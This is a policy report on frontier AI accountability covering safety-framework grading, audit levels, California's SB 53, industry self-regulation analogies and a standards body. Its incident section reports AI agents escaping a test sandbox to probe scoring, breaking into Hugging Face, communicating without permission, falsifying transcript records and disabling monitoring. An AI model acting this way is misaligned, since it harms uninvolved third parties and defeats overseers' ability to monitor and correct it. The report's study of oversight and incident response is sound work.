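After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI developers published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

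They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get 54 per cent overall, and the gap was widest for governance:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified, and seven scored zero on internal audit. All scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. For major steps such as pausing development, most left themselves free not to act by using phrases like "may consider". Several measured their own risk relative to competitors', which would let the whole industry lower its standards together.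 Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

The authors work at SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, also led the work that proposed the standard they used. A company could fairly reply that it never accepted that standard. The 54 per cent figure is better evidence against claims that stronger promises are impractical, because each of them has already been made by at least one competitor.

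These grades also depend on what companies write down, so a careful company with a short policy would score worse than one that ignored an excellent policy. Somebody has to look inside a company to find out what it does in practice.

### What an outside auditor would see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with secure access to confidential material should verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, decision records and the models that only its staff use. An auditor who tested only the public chatbot might miss a riskier internal model or fail to notice that the model weights were easy to steal.

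They describe four levels of assurance, with very rough costs:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Obvious dangers, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months; partial access to models' internals, test logs, decision records and staff | Carelessness and selective reporting of test results | About $1 million or more |
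| 3 | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any concern | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

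At level 2, an auditor repeats only a sample of the company's own tests. Suppose a company has run 200 tests and misreported 5 of them. An auditor who repeats 20 at random has about a 41 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 5. A sample of this size would probably catch a company that misreports often, but would more likely than not miss one that misreports rarely.

To protect secrets, auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored devices it supplies, and only a few would see the most sensitive files. A sealed computing environment, like the one in Google DeepMind's trial, would protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried one, but only with small models not in commercial use. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed as fair.

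### Who pays and chooses the auditor

If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it, even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the company may not rehire a critical auditor. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting scandals showed what can happen when auditors rely on a few large clients.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the companies they examine, and would require waiting periods for people who move between a company and its auditor. Other industries treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's income as a threat to its independence. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may be unworkable for AI auditing. An auditor paid equally by six clients would already get 17 per cent of its income from each.

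At level 3, they say, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. They wanted progress on new ways to fund audits by the end of 2026. They also propose an oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises US financial auditors, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A coordination body could collect fees from its members and assign the auditors. But if the same companies controlled its board, they would still choose their auditors indirectly.

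### Cost, scarce auditors and false comfort

Brundage and colleagues concede that audits will always cost money, though automation may make them cheaper. They suggest matching the level of auditing to the risk, and argue that one good audit could save many customers from carrying out their own checks. Cost is a weak objection for a frontier company, since $1 million is a small part of its budget.

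The shortage of auditors is more serious. The work needs specialists in several fields, and many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues propose combining small specialist groups with large professional firms, and training academics to help with audits. Academics could add a lot of capacity, but those who rely on a company for model access would not be fully independent of it.

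An audit may also give false comfort. Developers change their models often, so a favourable report can be out of date within weeks, and auditors may end up following a checklist without looking further. Brundage and colleagues reply that each report should state its level of assurance and its assumptions, and lapse automatically when something important changes. They also want auditors to be free to follow unexpected leads. These are good rules, but many buyers will probably read only the word "audited". Financial auditors have long had this problem, because the public tends to believe an audit guarantees there was no fraud.

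Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models or insure against AI risks, and those organisations might gain business if audits became common. The paper notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

### What audits would require of smaller developers

The proposal covers companies whose closed models are no more than a year behind the best. Firms that build apps on someone else's model would not need this kind of audit, and only parts of the scheme suit open-weight models. Most smaller developers would therefore avoid the direct cost of an audit.

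A start-up that trained a closed model near the frontier would have to find at least $300,000 for the lowest level of audit and release staff for interviews and document requests, perhaps just before a launch. The Frontier Model Forum's entire revenue for fiscal 2025, $3 million, would have paid for only five to ten such audits. A coordination body could reduce the work by agreeing on one set of documents that every auditor and customer would accept.

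Audits could also affect smaller developers indirectly. Insurers might offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI. A small firm that builds on an audited model could benefit from both, but one that offers its own open-weight model might lose sales because it has no comparable certificate.

### What California's law has added

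California has made some of these promises legally binding through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines the law. It describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues had outlined this approach in their report for California. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

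Summaries by O'Melveny, National Law Review and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* show how the law goes beyond voluntary disclosure:

| Subject | Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, review it every year and update it within 30 days of a material change | Large frontier developers |
| New models | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed frontier model | All frontier developers |
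| Models in internal use | Report catastrophic risks regularly to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Large frontier developers |
| Critical safety incidents | Notify that office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | All frontier developers |
| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate against staff who handle critical safety incidents | All frontier developers |

Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The whistleblower protection might not cover an engineer with no responsibility for safety incidents.

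The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its own framework came in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence.

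OpenAI's commitment specified an action, but not clearly when it applied or what evidence would show whether the company had kept it. OpenAI itself largely judged whether it had complied, although the state attorney general can now take a company to court. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. This uncertainty could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because a vague promise is harder to break. To prevent this, regulators would need to set minimum requirements for the wording.

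ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favourable, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both positions are reasonable. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published its framework and safety report, but publication alone could not settle which of them was right.

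The reporting rules also missed an important case. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Figures on how often companies have reported other incidents are not yet public. The state's annual summaries begin in January 2027, according to ZwillGen.

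In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report discloses that two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

California has started to build a supply of auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations, with approval criteria due by May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to accept an audit.

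On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that would go much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for state standards that all AI companies must follow, and for independent testing during training, development and deployment. If lawmakers applied the testing requirement to every developer, a ten-person firm could face costs that Brundage and colleagues had proposed imposing only on companies near the frontier.

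## Responding when a participant causes harm

Checks and audits make harm less likely, but eventually a participant will cause some. The others will then judge that participant by how soon it warned them, how much it admitted and what it did to repair the harm.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for ways to cheat. Smaller developers and academic groups rely on Hugging Face to store and share their models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 18 million individual users and 200,000 business customers that September. The test therefore put at risk many people who had no say in how OpenAI ran it.

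### Who found the break-in, and who told whom

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public before anyone knew who was responsible. This timeline draws on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, advises users to replace their access tokens, and says it has told law enforcement |
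| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to investigate, but it sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacts Hugging Face. The two companies compare evidence and find the link |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

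OpenAI acted quickly once it had evidence. It contacted Hugging Face the same day, before it was sure of the connection, and told the public a day later. But a week had passed since the break-in ended, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI called about them.

In its first public notice, in July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. Readers learned only in August that this discovery came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, however, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Including the discovery date in the July notice would have prevented much of this dispute.

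OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the test. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to the agents' test and advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, told the supplier about the flaw and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. In its August report, OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Some of its employees had seen related behaviour as early as May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance in July.

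### What help Hugging Face received, and what it asked for

OpenAI helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack and contributed to its published account. It also notified the owners of other services where its agents had used exposed passwords, and gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets approved security teams use its models with fewer restrictions.

This access met a need. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Its staff ran an open-weight model on their own computers instead. A university laboratory without such computers might have had no good alternative, so a coordination body could usefully approve emergency investigators in advance, including some who would work for small organisations.

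Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was conciliatory at first and saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By 25 July, after meeting OpenAI executives, Delangue was publicly asking for more. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* noted that neither request was a lawsuit.

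OpenAI met the first request in part. Fortune reported that at the end of July OpenAI had published only seven bullet points, compared with Hugging Face's 23-page account. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report, but not the full records of what the agents did, which could have helped attackers and exposed Hugging Face's secrets. The report's action plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but not compensation. The $100 million figure was a negotiating position rather than an estimate of the damage, and the computing power would also have helped Hugging Face's business. Still, an organisation that has spent weeks cleaning up after someone else's test has a fair claim to recover at least its costs.

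### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about their data. METR took no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

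The investigators had unusually good access, with about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's first account, which had said the models were going after the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

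This evidence left out a small fraction of the agents' activity. The investigators had so much data that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record.

The limits on METR's scope matter more for trust. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later damage to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs. METR could therefore explain what the agents did, but not judge why staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. A partner deciding whether to trust OpenAI again would probably care more about the staff's decision.

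OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from over 100 in METR's private version, and its comments led METR to change some of the structure, emphasis and tone. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text, and it stated that OpenAI had not. This is a good safeguard because a company that cuts too much risks a public warning on the first page.

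METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It admitted that this had affected some judgement calls but stood by its substantive conclusions. Readers can reasonably rely on the report's facts while treating its praise for OpenAI's openness with more caution.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July. It has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and put staff on call day and night for the most severe alerts, whom it expects to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. With hindsight, the company estimates that its new monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they reached Hugging Face, but METR did not check this estimate. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

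METR has since asked for more than it got in August. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by agents from major developers. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst of these, with access to the models and their training data.

### California's lawsuit and the price of candour

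On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its practices are a public nuisance. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices.

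The state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. It could be much larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled, but the loss of profits and the court's orders probably worry the company more.

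Other developers will notice that Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it. The complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer could conclude that a company should investigate less, write less down and publish only what the law requires.

However, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas largely with public material and "self-serving blog posts". OpenAI disputes this and points to its technical report, METR's investigation and its notices to affected organisations. No court has yet decided who is right, but the allegations show that withholding information carries legal risks too.

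OpenAI published in August despite legal pressure. *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (MLex, 2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general had already told the company, early that month, to keep everything related to the break-in. One company's candour also does not explain all the lawsuits. Four days before California sued, four non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over a wider set of incidents (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

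Companies will probably respond by saying less about near misses that only their own staff know about, while still announcing large incidents, which they can seldom hide. Near misses are often the more useful warnings. A state could reduce this problem by asking for lower penalties when a company reports an incident promptly and higher penalties when it conceals one.

### Sharing, reporting and response

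The Frontier Model Forum's advice to keep information sharing separate from incident reporting dates from May 2026, two months before the break-in. The same document distinguishes both from incident response. The examples in the last row apply all three to the OpenAI case:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continually | Within a set time after a defined event | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
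| Who is involved | Companies, researchers and governments exchange what they know | A company notifies an authority | The company, those affected and any specialists they need |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let the authority oversee safety | To contain the harm and recover |
| Example | Telling other developers about the alert of 27 June | Telling a regulator about the break-in | Calling Hugging Face on 20 July |

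Suppose an engineer wants to warn other companies about the June alert, which has so far harmed nobody outside the company. If the warning also counts as a report to a regulator, a lawyer has to decide whether it admits a violation and whether a legal deadline has started. The engineer may wait two weeks for an answer, or decide not to ask. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and early signs, and formal reports for events that meet a precise definition.

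Requiring a company to report on an incident while it is still responding can also do harm. A company that must explain the cause within a day may send the authority a guess, and the people needed to contain the harm may be busy writing the report. The authority also needs staff who can act on the reports.

Separate reporting channels only work if at least one of them reaches the people in danger. The Forum's members would have to file incident reports, so they benefit from a narrow definition of an incident. California's definition was narrow enough to exclude the break-in. A warning sent through the Forum's own exchange in June would not have reached Hugging Face either, because Hugging Face is not a member.

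### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

The Federal Aviation Administration responded with a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA began receiving the reports in 1976. NASA is a neutral recipient because it has no power to punish pilots. The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, still works this way.

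A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details before adding the account to a public database. They also send warnings about urgent hazards.

FAA rules prohibit the agency from punishing anyone on the basis of safety reports sent to NASA, although it can still act on evidence from elsewhere. It records any violation it finds that way but waives the fine or suspension if the person reported it within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names left in.

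A similar scheme for AI could have protected an engineer who reported the alert of 27 June, but it would not have protected OpenAI from the consequences of the break-in, which resembles an accident more than a near miss. That limit seems right, because it would give people a reason to report early without letting anyone use a report to escape responsibility for serious harm.

Some features of aviation's reporting scheme would be hard to copy. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier companies, so readers might be able to tell which company a report about a thousand agents in a cybersecurity test came from, even with every name removed. The recipient could reduce this risk by delaying publication and combining several reports into one warning. Aviation's scheme also mainly protects individuals, whereas a company decides how to test its models and might take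 more risks if it could gain protection by submitting a form. An AI scheme should therefore protect employees generously and companies much less. Reports should not go to a body that frontier companies fund and control.

### What to do after an incident

A coordination body should agree on a procedure before it needs one, since the company at fault will find it hard to accept new duties during a crisis. The steps below are listed in the order they should start, though several will overlap.

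1. **Warn those affected.** The company should call as soon as it has a credible suspicion, and tell the other organisation what to shut down or replace. It can explain the cause later. If the victim learns of the danger from its own logs or a newspaper, this step has failed.

2. **Preserve evidence.** Staff should copy the logs, the agents' transcripts, the exact model and their own messages before they clean up, unless waiting would let the harm spread. An outsider should hold a second copy, particularly if agents could have altered the first. Gaps that begin at the moment of the clean-up are a bad sign, as is an investigator who has to work from the company's summaries.

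3. **Appoint an outside investigator.** The coordination body should choose the investigator with the victim's agreement and pay from a common fund. The investigation should begin with the first missed warning and include the decisions of managers. A company that can exclude its own conduct from the questions has bought a technical study, however good, and outsiders will still be asking who let the test continue.

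4. **Publish.** A short notice should appear within days, with the date of each discovery and a deadline for the full report. The victim should be free to publish its own account. The body should worry if the deadline slips without a reason, or if important facts first emerge in court papers.

5. **Repair the damage.** The company should at least pay for the victim's staff time, outside specialists and replacement systems. If five people at a small laboratory each lose two weeks, it has lost ten weeks of work that it may not be able to replace. An independent person can settle the amount. When a victim has to bargain on social media, as Delangue did, the procedure has not given it anywhere better to go.

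6. **Change the rules.** Each finding should lead to a specific change with an owner and a date. After the June alert, for example, the new rule might let any member of staff on call stop a test without asking a manager. The body should then stage a false alarm to see whether somebody does. If the test keeps running, the company has changed the document but not the practice, and other participants, or the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up, would have good reason to object to its next risky test.

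## Giving a shared body power to enforce rules

In most of the bodies described so far, a company can run a risky test despite the other members' objections. The others may complain, publish their objections or leave. In the autumn of 2026 the industry argued about whether a shared body should have more power than that. Two older industries provide some evidence, because one gave its shared body ways to penalize a careless member and the other at first did not.

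### When a rule needs a penalty

Many shared rules need no enforcement. A company that ignores a common scale for rating jailbreaks mostly inconveniences itself, because it can't compare its findings with anyone else's. A rule needs a penalty when one participant can gain by breaking it while the others follow it, especially if the breach is hard to detect and the harm falls on somebody else.

The harsher version of the earlier example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, shows how large the penalty must be. Two careful firms get 4 each, and two racing firms get 2 each. A firm that races against a careful rival gets 5, and the careful rival gets 0. Now suppose a shared body punishes racing, and call the expected penalty E, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the body detects the breach. If the firm thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, care is the better choice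 when:

4p > (5 − E)p + (2 − E)(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 2 − E

If E is below 1, the firm should race however much it trusts its rival. If E is 1.5, it should be careful once it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will be careful too. If E is above 2, it should be careful even if it expects its rival to race. A moderate penalty therefore works only among firms that already trust each other somewhat, while a large one can work without trust.

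Effective penalties would have to be very large. If a company expects to earn an extra $40 million by skipping promised tests and has a 25 per cent chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $160 million to make skipping them unprofitable on average. At the same detection rate, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would deter only violations that gain a company less than $250,000.

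An expelled company loses only the benefits of membership. In the invented yearly account, a large firm gained $200,000 from taking part, and few companies would delay a profitable launch to keep that sum. Expulsion becomes a serious threat when membership provides something a company cannot do without, such as insurance or permission to trade.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments but recovered in time. Eighteen months later, a similar failure at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of a reactor's core. The operators there had never received a clear warning about the Ohio incident.

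After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the companies' position, because another meltdown anywhere might have led the public to demand that every plant close.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other operators, who know the work too well to be easily fooled. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private meeting, so a poor rating embarrasses them in front of their peers. It also costs money, because the operators' mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums.

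The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs this arrangement with its power to fine an operator or close a plant. In March 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. After the shutdown, INPO took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO knew about the problem first, but its criticism carried much more weight once the regulator had acted.

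Emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants became much rarer during the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison. INPO and the regulator also failed to prevent a serious lapse at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

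INPO keeps its ratings from the public. This probably makes plant staff more candid, but people living near a reactor have to trust ratings they cannot see. A project of the campaign group Public Citizen spent years in court trying to obtain INPO reports from the regulator, and lost in 1992.

### A chemical industry programme without penalties

Responsible Care also followed a disaster. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's main trade association adopted the programme in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling emergencies. But for more than a decade no outsider had to check whether they did, and the association did not expel companies for breaking the codes.

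King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They followed thousands of plants from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register in which plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. To judge whether each company was cleaner or dirtier than its peers, they estimated what a plant of a given size and industry would normally release.

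The comparison with non-members matters because pollution was falling across the industry. Suppose members' emissions fell from 130 units to 110 while non-members' fell from 100 to 80. The members could truthfully advertise a 15 per cent cut, but non-members managed 20 per cent without the programme. (These figures are invented.)

King and Lenox found that companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. A badge that requires little proof is most valuable to a company with a poor reputation. Once such companies have joined, the public can learn less about any member from the badge, so careful companies have less reason to earn it.

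Companies were not randomly assigned to the programme, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study's data did not capture. Companies also reported their own emissions, so one that began measuring them more honestly would have appeared to pollute more.

Later research supports the finding on pollution but suggests that membership had mixed effects overall. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion paper on industrial accidents, the same economists found that membership cut the accident rate by roughly two-thirds.

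One plausible explanation is that an explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies may need only good advice to avoid harming themselves, but a penalty to stop harming others. If so, AI companies will be fairly willing to share methods for protecting their model weights, but will need more pressure to delay a model that mainly endangers other people.

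Expulsion is a mild penalty, but a credible threat of it may be enough to keep the worst companies from joining for show. Lenox and Nash (2003) reached this conclusion in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, which compared four trade associations' programmes. The chemical association began to require outside certification in the 2000s.

### What AI shares with each industry

| Condition | US nuclear power after 1979 | US chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
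|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Strongly | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Members compete for customers | Hardly, since most were local monopolies | Yes | Fiercely |
| Outsiders inspect members | Yes | No | Sometimes, if the company agrees |
| Insurers reward good ratings | Yes | Not through the programme | Not in any established way |
| A regulator can stop dangerous work | Yes | In some cases | Not under published federal rules |

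Like nuclear operators, the leading AI companies are few, know one another well and fear a disaster that would discredit them all. There are already signs that one company's failure brings blame on the others. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI in general.

Competition among AI companies is much more like competition among chemical companies than among nuclear operators. A nuclear operator could show a visiting engineer from another state almost everything, because the engineer's employer was not going to take its customers. An AI company has good reason to keep a rival's engineer away from its training methods, so an AI version of INPO would need inspectors who don't work for any competitor. It would also need an agreed way to measure safety, since a ranking based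 on a poor test would punish the wrong companies.

### The brokers' regulator and Hassabis's proposal

AI companies have mostly looked to finance for a model. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning the industry funds it to make and enforce rules for its members. It examines US brokerage firms and can fine them or bar them from the business.

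FINRA's power to enforce rules comes from the law, which requires nearly all firms to join before they can trade securities for the public. Expulsion can therefore end a firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. On FINRA's board, directors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside, and small firms elect three directors, the same number as large firms.

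Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI on 14 July 2026. He wanted the United States to create a body that would test the most powerful systems before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that its funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", so that it could attract excellent staff and pay for computing power.

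Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published their own plans around the same time. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported that all three wanted independent tests before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. They disagreed about how much power the federal government should have.

### How the plan lost its government supervisor

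The companies first sought a body with federal oversight. According to anonymous sources cited in 李's Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the order stalled. The account attributes the delay to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did any more. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reported that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea.

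On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. Much of what the public knows about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to that publication:

| Subject | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | OpenAI is working with Anthropic and Google | OpenAI said so on 15 September |
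| Origin | Hassabis's proposal, modelled on FINRA | OpenAI said so on 15 September |
| Name | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, tentatively | Anonymous sources |
| Launch | By the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | Anonymous sources |
| Government's role | No oversight | Anonymous sources |
| Functions | Support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn earlier promises into specific practices, and certify auditors | Anonymous sources |
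| Penalties | None described | Gap in the reports |

By early December, the companies had not announced a launch or settled whether the authority would run its own tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models, but 李 reported that some members of the working group think it has too few resources. If both bodies tested the same models, a company could advertise the more favorable result.

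The reported candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser include Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who advised President Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Accounts differ on how far the search had gone. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about running the authority, while 李 noted that nobody had formally approached some people on the list.

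Independence will be hard to arrange, as the positions of two possible scientific advisers show. Beth Barnes runs METR, which might need the authority's certificate to audit frontier companies. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The authority would want to consult both experts, but it would be better to keep them out of decisions about METR or OpenAI.

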